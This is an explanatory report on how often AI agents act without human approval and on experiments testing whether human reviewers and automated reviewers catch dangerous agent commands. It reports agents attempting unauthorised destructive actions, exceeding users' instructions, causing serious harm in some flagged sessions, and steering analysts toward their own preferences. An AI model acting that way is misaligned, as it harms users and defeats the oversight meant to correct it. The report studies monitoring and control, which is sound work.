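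## How often agents run without a person, in usage records and surveys

Nobody appears to have measured what share of all AI agents run without a person. The best evidence covers Anthropic's products. In a sample from late 2025 and early 2026, at least 27% of tool calls that customers' agents made through Claude had no visible human involvement, and the most experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in over 40% of their sessions. Figures from later in 2026 suggest that approval has since become rarer. Results from surveys of organisations are more mixed, partly because the surveys cover different things.

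### Anthropic's study of February 2026

Anthropic used two kinds of records. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which customers' own software sends requests to Claude. The calls came from thousands of customers, but Anthropic had to examine each one in isolation. The second came from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow entire sessions. These records are much more detailed, but they cover a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software engineering.

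The researchers could not inspect the data by hand because of privacy constraints, so they had Claude classify it. For each API call, Claude read the surrounding instructions and conversation, then estimated how complex the task was, whether a human was involved, and whether the action was reversible.

| What Claude estimated | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| A human was in the loop in some way | 73% |
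| The agent had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement | 80% |
| The action was irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| A human was involved, on the simplest tasks (such as editing a line of code) | 87% |
| A human was involved, on highly complex tasks (such as writing a compiler) | 67% |

"In the loop in some way" is broader than the usual meaning of "in the loop", since it would seem to include someone who steered the conversation but approved nothing.

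The share of calls with no visible human rises from 13% on the simplest tasks to 33% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that the experienced users who give agents more freedom may also bring them harder tasks. The pattern is unwelcome because complex work is usually harder to check afterwards too.

The low share of irreversible actions is more reassuring, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 tool calls. At that rate, a job of 120 calls like the furniture shop's would include about one irreversible action on average. The headline figures also do not show how many of the irreversible calls had a human involved, which would be a better measure of the danger than the 73%. Since 0.8% is so much smaller than 27%, a person could have been involved in all of those calls or in none.

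Anthropic could not always tell whether an action had real effects. For example, it does not know whether the financial trades in the sample went through, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests. Calls that scored high on both risk and autonomy were rare but did occur.

### Why 73% is an upper bound

Anthropic's researchers checked some of Claude's classifications and found that most of the errors overstated human involvement. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes counted text from people who were not directing the agent. For example, an agent that moderates comments reads messages from people who are not supervising it.

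Correcting such errors can only lower the 73%. Suppose Claude classifies 1,000 calls and finds a human in 730 of them. If one in ten of those findings is wrong, 73 calls must be added to the 270 in which Claude found nobody, so 343 calls had no human. The share of calls without a visible human is therefore at least 27% and probably higher.

However, a person Anthropic cannot see may still check the work. For example, an agent might prepare refunds overnight, and a clerk might release them the next morning in a different program. The agent would appear in Anthropic's records to have acted alone, even though no refund was paid until the clerk released it. The 27% is therefore a minimum for calls without a visible human, but the share of calls that nobody ever checks could be higher or lower than that.

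### A share of tool calls is not a share of agents

Anthropic sampled tool calls, so an agent that makes thousands of calls a day was far more likely to appear in the sample than one that makes ten. The same 73% could therefore come from two very different situations. In the two invented markets below, agents make 1,000 calls a day in total.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| One busy agent | Makes 730 calls while a developer supervises it | Makes 270 calls overnight with nobody there |
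| Small agents | 27 agents make 10 calls each with nobody there | 73 agents make 10 calls each under supervision |
| Calls with a human | 73% | 73% |
| Agents with a human | 1 of 28 (4%) | 73 of 74 (99%) |

Almost all agents in Market A run without a person, while almost none in Market B do. A regulator who wants to know how many companies supervise their agents would need the last row, which cannot be calculated from Anthropic's sample.

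Anthropic acknowledges that its method gives extra weight to work with many steps, such as software projects in which an agent edits files repeatedly. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. The 73% therefore reflects coding more than it reflects the work of agents in accounts departments or call centres. Software is also unusually easy to check, because people can run it to see whether it works, so they may oversee agents differently in other fields.

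### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic found that more experienced Claude Code users turned on full auto-approve more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust. That is probably part of the explanation, but manual approval was the default at the time, so some people may have changed the setting once they knew the product. The heaviest users may also have differed from the others from the start, preferring auto-approve from the first week because of how much they used the product. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the mid-February study had averaged about five a day.

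More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the agent's work from the user's request until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.) Anthropic bases its case against rules that require approvals on this pattern.

The rise in interruptions suggests that some of these users were paying attention, but many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some because they had enough help to continue by themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they add context or a correction in about 3% of turns (9% × 32%).

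The records cannot show whether users were watching during the other 91% of turns, because a user who watched closely and saw nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who was away. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff probably intervened less at least partly because Claude had improved and needed less help.

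Claude can also stop to ask a person for input. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

Independent data do not support this finding. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. The developers were early adopters working in the open, which may explain part of the difference. But if 3% is closer to normal, people cannot rely on the agent to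 tell them when it needs supervision.

These developers mostly supervised their agents after each turn. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. These corrections, rejections and failure reports were about as common in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developers kept. Such sessions grew from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. So people who leave nearly all the coding to an agent may still review the result.

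Their reviews still missed many problems. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the finished code and found about 3.8 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in code from these sessions as in code that people had written themselves. Developers may never notice such vulnerabilities, which are less obvious than a program failing to run.

### How long agents work between stops

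In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

This growth was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which brought in people with different habits. Anthropic suspects that other users returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

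Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. Neither figure shows whether a person was present, since someone could watch an agent for all 55 minutes or be away during 20 seconds in which it deletes a file.

Even one turn in a thousand adds up across a widely used product. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, reports that a typical session has about four turns. A million such sessions would therefore contain about four million turns, about 4,000 of them above the 99.9th percentile.

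The same analysis suggests that people leave much of the work to the agent even when they are present. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes to over 100. Prompts from experts in the task led to about 12 actions on average, and prompts from novices to about five.

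The furniture shop's mistake would fit this division of labour, because the agent chose the rule about phone numbers. A user can be active throughout a session and never learn that the agent made such a decision.

All these Claude Code figures leave out non-interactive use, in which a script or a schedule can start the agent and nobody needs to be at the keyboard. A person is most likely to be absent in this kind of use. Anthropic calls it "a substantial share of activity" and says that measuring it is a priority.

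### How people answered prompts by mid-2026

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post Anthropic published in August, gives more direct evidence on approval. The settings figures in the table are for June 2026.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that started with permission checks off | 25% |
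| Users who had at some point bypassed the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt | 49.5% |

A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to run a program or delete a folder. An agent with unrestricted access to the shell can do most things its user can.

Anthropic argues that an approval rate as high as 97% suggests many people click through without reading. That may well be true, but the rate alone cannot prove it, because even a perfectly careful user would approve 97 of every 100 prompts if 97 were for harmless actions. Judging users requires knowing how many requests they should have refused. Anthropic tried to find this out in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, described in the next section.

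The 39% rejection rate for plans also may not support Anthropic's inference that people examine plans more closely than single commands. People may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, whereas they usually refuse a command because it looks risky or wrong. They could therefore give both equal attention and still reject far more plans. Anthropic's interpretation is still plausible, since a plan is easier to understand and arrives before any work is done.

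Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, also recommend keeping these two kinds of refusal apart. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide whether to approve agents' requests. The practitioners considered an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and how well they knew the agent. How closely they checked also depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The researchers warn that a user who keeps approving the same request may be tired of being asked, so software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, as a "don't ask again" button does.

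The settings are better evidence than the approval rate because they record a deliberate choice, but the 62% combines people who once chose "don't ask again" with people who routinely switch off all the checks. The 25% is clearer because it is the share of interactive sessions in which the agent started out free to act without asking. Users can change the setting during a session, so it does not measure how much work agents did without checks.

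The 49.5% figure for standing rules may be the most worrying. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command that starts a general programming tool such as Python. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent, because a Python program can do almost anything on the computer. Nearly all of the 49.5% had therefore given the agent very broad freedom, though some probably thought they were only skipping a few tedious prompts. A count of sessions with the checks formally off would miss these people. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

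Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval, so it had a reason to choose numbers that make manual approval look weak. Since 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In this mode, an automated reviewer allows or blocks each action, and Claude Code returns to manual approval if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

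The February and June figures therefore describe a product that has since changed. People almost certainly approve a smaller share of Claude Code's actions than they did in February, when manual approval was the default. How much protection they have lost depends on how well they reviewed approval prompts before and how well the automated reviewer checks actions now.

### What is known about other companies' agents

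OpenAI has apparently not published how often Codex customers turn off approval. The closest figures come from its own use of Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no review. An automated reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and rejected seven. After those seven rejections, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

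With manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts instead of three questions, but the sandbox would still have allowed about 93% of the actions without a prompt. A person therefore approves only some actions under "manual approval", which can be reasonable when there is a sandbox. The exceptions are again the weakness, since Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed all commands beginning with "python", as many Claude Code users did.

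*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to measure how much work people delegate. During one week in June 2026, about two-thirds of outside users never had more than one Codex agent working at a time. Across all users, more than 10% ran at least three at once at some point that week. Among OpenAI staff, nearly 29% ran five or more.

The top 1% of OpenAI's staff each started about 71 hours of agent work on an average day, which is too much for one person to watch. If all of it ran during a ten-hour working day, each user would have about seven agents running at once. These users must rely on approval requests, automated checks or later review, but Johnston and colleagues measured running time, not which of these methods people used.

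The tasks are also getting bigger. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that, by May, 25.6% of a sample of individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated the times, so OpenAI treats them as approximate. The figure is a share of users, not tasks, so it includes anyone who made one large request among hundreds of small ones.

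No comparable approval data seem to exist for Google's or Microsoft's agents, or for the platforms businesses use to build their own. The logs that Baumann and colleagues collected cover Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and other coding agents, so outsiders could study some of these products independently. But about 69% of the data come from Claude Code. Most of what is known about approval in practice therefore concerns Claude Code, and much of it comes from Anthropic, the company that makes it.

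### What organisations say in surveys

Surveys can reach business agents that usage records miss. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, and focused on 86 systems already in use or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams. The survey and interviews took place between April and November 2025.

The survey's main result suggests that people let agents work alone only for short runs. Sixty-eight per cent of the systems could take at most ten steps before they needed human input, and 47% could take at most four. Only 60 respondents answered this question, so the percentages represent about 41 and 28 systems. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited people through agent conferences, an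 online course, social media and professional contacts. They advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

A bigger problem is the wording of the question, which was how many steps the agent could take "until user input is required". User input need not be supervision. A customer service agent may look up an order, write a reply and then wait for the customer's next message. It needs user input after two or three steps, but the customer cannot see or correct what the agent did in the company's records. About 40% of the deployed systems mainly served external customers. The question was also about what a system was designed to do, which may differ from what it did in use.

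Most of the systems in the survey take at most ten steps, whereas Claude Code takes an average of ten actions per prompt and more than a hundred for some prompts. The similarity between the two figures is therefore misleading.

Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of the deployed agents in their survey relied on "human-in-the-loop evaluation". This refers to the methods that made builders confident in the quality of an agent's output, such as expert review or deliberate attempts to make the agent fail. Some of these checks happen before the agent is in use, so the figure does not mean that a person approved the actions of 74% of agents. Only 31 people answered the question.

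The interviews show more clearly how the teams stayed in control. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. Some teams also gave their agents read-only access, so the agents could do little direct harm however many steps they took. One of these agents diagnosed faults in a computer system and proposed a fix, but engineers had to carry it out.

*The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports more recent survey results from JumpCloud, a company that sells software for managing IT systems and access. In July 2026, 25% of organisations required a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand, down from 40% six months earlier. The share that let AI take such actions with full autonomy rose from 11% to 26%. The most common arrangement, at 44%, was automated review after the action.

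These figures total 95%, which suggests that they are answers to a single question. If so, about 70% of organisations let agents take high-risk actions without a person's prior approval, which is worse than the headline implies. The 70% includes the 26% that allow full autonomy and those that use automated review after the event, because that review also lets the action happen before anyone has seen it.

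These figures come from a vendor, and the article promotes both the full report and the kind of controls that JumpCloud sells. Krishna doesn't give the sample size, the wording of the questions or any description of the respondents. Part of the fall from 40% to 25% could reflect different respondents in the two rounds. "High-risk" covers actions inside communication platforms as well as critical databases, so it might include a bot that posts meeting reminders.

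The direction of the change JumpCloud reports is more credible than its size, because the use of broad permission rules in Claude Code has also grown. The change is consistent with the survey by Pan and colleagues, which asked about the design of individual systems in 2025, while JumpCloud reports organisations' policies in 2026. Pan and colleagues now plan to audit deployed systems directly, which could show whether agents that are said to stop after ten steps actually do.

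## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch dangerous actions

People who approve an AI agent's actions one by one let many dangerous ones through. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each saw one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. The company's automated reviewer, a separate AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). In smaller experiments by researchers outside Anthropic, people caught roughly 40% to 75% of the bad actions or wrong results, but such errors were much more common in those experiments than in ordinary work.

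These figures come from tests in which the researchers knew which requests or results people should have rejected, whereas the 97% approval rate comes from Claude Code's usage records.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

A research vendor recruited the testers, who worked in a test environment. They knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command could do no harm.

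Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same throughout. Testers approved most dangerous commands even early on, so a long run of prompts explains only part of why they approved so many.

Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when each tester saw the command, or how many saw it late. Some of the decline could therefore reflect differences between testers. For example, those who clicked through quickly may have reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones.

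The published counts also include the disagreements. The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people blocked six that the automated reviewer allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

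If either the person or the automated reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands (89.6%). The automated reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person would have caught about one more in every 175 dangerous commands.

People also blocked a smaller share of the commands that the automated reviewer missed (6 of 116, or 5.2%) than of those it caught (137 of 937, or 14.6%). If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, people would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. This overlap made human review less useful, because a second check is most valuable when it catches what the first one misses.

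### When the person has the last word

The 89.6% figure depends on how a product combines the two checks. If the automated reviewer could only pass actions to a person to decide, and the testers had behaved the same way, they would have let through 800 of the 937 commands it stopped. Only 13% of all dangerous commands would have stayed blocked.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found a large loss of this kind, although people would probably look harder at a request if they knew a reviewer had singled it out. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what its user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

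For 44 of the participants, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven that went too far. The participants approved those seven 46% of the time, so the arrangement as a whole blocked them only 54% of the time.

Another 34 participants decided on all 18 actions themselves and blocked 60% of the overreaching ones. People who answered about half as many prompts were therefore no better at refusing the bad ones, though a day of 18 actions may be too short for the number of prompts to matter.

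The remaining 35 participants wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, so this group blocked only about 40% of all overreach. Participants in all three groups reported a similar, high sense of control, so a company would learn little by asking its staff whether they feel in charge of an agent.

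Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not requested but might well have welcomed. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts both as overreach, so a 60% blocking rate understates how often people blocked the more serious actions.

### How much Anthropic's test can show

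With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The doubts concern the setting.

The testers were working on an artificial project with code that was not theirs, so a destructive command would not have harmed them even if it had run. Any who assumed that a research vendor was unlikely to let them do real damage were right. Developers who see a command that would erase their own company's database have much more reason to refuse it, so the refusal rate in serious work could be a good deal higher than 13.6%.

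Other features of the test probably made people look better at catching dangerous commands than they are. The testers knew they were being assessed, which usually encourages care, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Real mistakes are often less obvious. For example, the furniture shop's bad merge at call 31 would look like dozens of correct merges.

Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the experiment cannot show whether a few people catch nearly everything while most catch nothing, or whether everyone catches about one in seven. An employer would need to choose the right reviewers in the first case and change the system of review in the second.

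As with its usage figures, Anthropic was promoting its own product, and it reports that business customers who adopted automated review submit about 25% more code changes. The test used plainly dangerous commands, which favored the automated reviewer because Anthropic built it to block irreversible or destructive actions. The announcement does not include the commands, so outsiders cannot easily judge how obvious they were or repeat the test.

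The test also included only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A score on it therefore means little without a false-alarm rate. Anthropic had reported in March that the automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. That rate is too low for indiscriminate blocking to explain the 89%.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but he points out that the automated reviewer let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the system resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

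None of these objections is likely to reverse a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%. Even if real stakes tripled the human rate, people would catch only about 41% of clearly dangerous commands. The 13.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often professional developers catch dangerous actions in their own systems, because nobody has measured that.

### Automated review becomes the default

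Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer as an option in Claude Code in March 2026. It became the default for many Claude Code customers that August and, starting in late October, in most other Claude apps. By early December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code on every plan.

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026. Within weeks, the mode that uses it accounted for most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text the models process. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused about 90% of artificial examples of an agent exceeding its instructions, but Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

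Artificial examples may be easier than real ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March that the company's automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted a dangerous action its user had not authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for an automated reviewer to catch.

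Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its documentation also recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven, but the advice still makes sense if someone who sets aside time to examine one important change does much better than someone answering a stream of prompts. The experiment did not include anyone reviewing changes that way.

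### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

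Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every level of severity it tested.

This comparison at least concerns real projects, where users had something to lose. However, it covers only flagged sessions, so readers cannot tell from the two percentages which mode causes more harm overall unless the safety systems flag both modes equally often. If people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 3,000 of the automated ones, then at Anthropic's rates 63 manual sessions and 72 automated sessions would contain serious harm. Automated review would have a much lower rate of harm among flagged sessions but slightly more harmful sessions in total. Anthropic has not published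 the numbers needed to rule this out.

The people and tasks may have differed too. Automated review was still optional in May and June, and some users may have kept manual approval for work in which a mistake would do the most damage. If so, sessions with automated review would have had fewer chances to cause serious damage. To separate the effect of the review method from that of the task, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random, which it could have done for a small share of users before changing the default.

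### People who check and still miss the error

The testers who approved a dangerous command may not have read it. In two other studies, many people whose main job was to check an agent's work still missed errors. These errors were faulty results, not dangerous commands, so the rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, faulty code that failed the supplied tests in another two, and faulty code that passed the tests in the remaining two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions, so passing them did not mean the code met every requirement.

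Participants corrected the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore could not rely on reviewers' confidence to find the reviews that missed a fault.

The researchers also traced how far each review got:

| Stage of the review | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
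| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

(Participants corrected two more faults by other routes.)

The largest drop was between the number of participants who checked the agent's work at all and the number who checked the right thing. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Some participants only asked the agent to check its own work, which looks careful in a log but leaves the agent to decide what might be wrong.

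Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners corrected 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the pattern holds more widely, companies should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the work rather than their experience with agents.

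Participants were more careful just after an obvious failure, but apparently not for long. They corrected 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they chose their checks and understood the results better. Practice on the tasks may explain part of the gain. The result is still encouraging, because employers could easily give reviewers the same kind of feedback.

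### Better displays and misplaced confidence

A long record of an agent's steps may not help people much either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, with 12 participants in each study. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft Research, and all the participants worked for a large technology company.

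In the first study, participants used the agent for three tasks at the same time, with its steps, summaries and screenshots available. Participants working with the agent got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer.

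The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. People found 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A reasonable sequence of steps can still contain an error such as a misread price, which a flowchart shows less clearly than the steps themselves.

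For the third study, the researchers combined the most promising features in a new display and compared it with the original. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (72.9%) with the original display and 37 of 48 (77.1%) with the new one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

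People found errors faster with the new display, averaging about 3.8 minutes compared with 4.5 without it. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is also uncertain, but it is a good reason to test how accurately people work with a new display before adopting it, even if users like it.

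People may also adopt an agent's choices when there is no error to find. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, another Anthropic study, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts examined data with a coding agent. For each of several decisions, a coin toss determined which of two reasonable options the agent favoured. On the analytical decisions, participants chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Both options were reasonable, so the study does not show that the analysts chose badly. But someone who approves the final recommendation may in effect be approving the agent's preferences.

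### What the prompt contains

More useful information can help people refuse dangerous actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent. Six were unsafe, and many of these were harmless on their own but broke the user's instructions because of something the agent had done earlier.

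For example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. If the permission prompt shows only this step, the reviewer sees an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, and has no reason to refuse.

The researchers gave each of four groups a different prompt:

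| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

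Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, and the difference between their results was small enough to be due to chance. The better prompts also took people about twice as long to answer as the shortest one and led them to refuse safe requests slightly more often.

The furniture shop's 120 prompts would take 66 minutes to review at 33 seconds each, compared with 40 minutes at the 20 seconds assumed earlier. If the shop asked for approval only for the three irreversible calls, the better prompts would add 39 seconds in total. A company that rarely asks for approval can therefore show reviewers the user's instructions and the relevant history without taking much more of their time.

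Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, in an experiment where every second request was unsafe. The experiments differ greatly in how common the bad items were:

| Experiment | Who reviewed | How common the bad items were | Share people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with some Python skills | Hidden faults in two of six tasks | 39% |
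| Hossain and colleagues, shortest prompt | 20 volunteers | Half of the requests | 45% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology employees | Half of the answers | 54% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | Seven of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best prompt | 20 volunteers | Half of the requests | 76% |

People did worst where the bad items were rarest, but the tasks and reviewers also differed, so the table doesn't establish that rarity was the cause. Dangerous requests are rarer still in ordinary work. In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, the automated reviewer rejected seven. The higher catch rates in the table therefore probably overstate how well human reviewers would do in ordinary work, although the lack of real stakes in all these experiments probably made them look worse. No one seems to have tested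 professionals reviewing rare dangerous actions on systems they were responsible for.

### What an approval rule would achieve

The experiments by Anthropic, Dissanayake and colleagues, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give lawmakers good reason not to treat a recorded approval as proof of supervision. In Anthropic's test, 910 people would have left a record of approving a dangerous command. Many participants in the other two studies accepted faulty work even after spending several minutes on a review, and a record of their time and effort would have looked like even stronger evidence of supervision. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to the user does not establish meaningful human responsibility.

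A reviewer who misses most mistakes can still be worth paying for when a mistake would be very expensive. In the earlier example of a deletion that would cost $10,000 if wrong, a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of mistakes, instead of half, still saves about $27 on average, which is more than the $5 cost of a five-minute review. If an automated reviewer has already checked the deletion, and the person adds as little as in Anthropic's test, the average saving falls to about $1.14. That would cover the cost of a 20-second review but not a five-minute one, unless the extra time made the person much more likely to catch mistakes the automated reviewer missed.

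This favours a rule that requires approval for a short list of expensive or irreversible actions and leaves routine ones to automated review. The rule would also need to specify what the reviewer must see, because otherwise an uninformative prompt such as "Delete 310 duplicates?" would satisfy it.

Regulators or employers could use Anthropic's method to measure how well reviewers catch dangerous requests. A company could occasionally replace a real request with a dangerous one that cannot run, and count how many of these its reviewers refuse. A hundred such requests would give a catch rate accurate to within about ten percentage points. The company would also have to count how many safe requests reviewers refuse, because otherwise they could pass the test by refusing everything.

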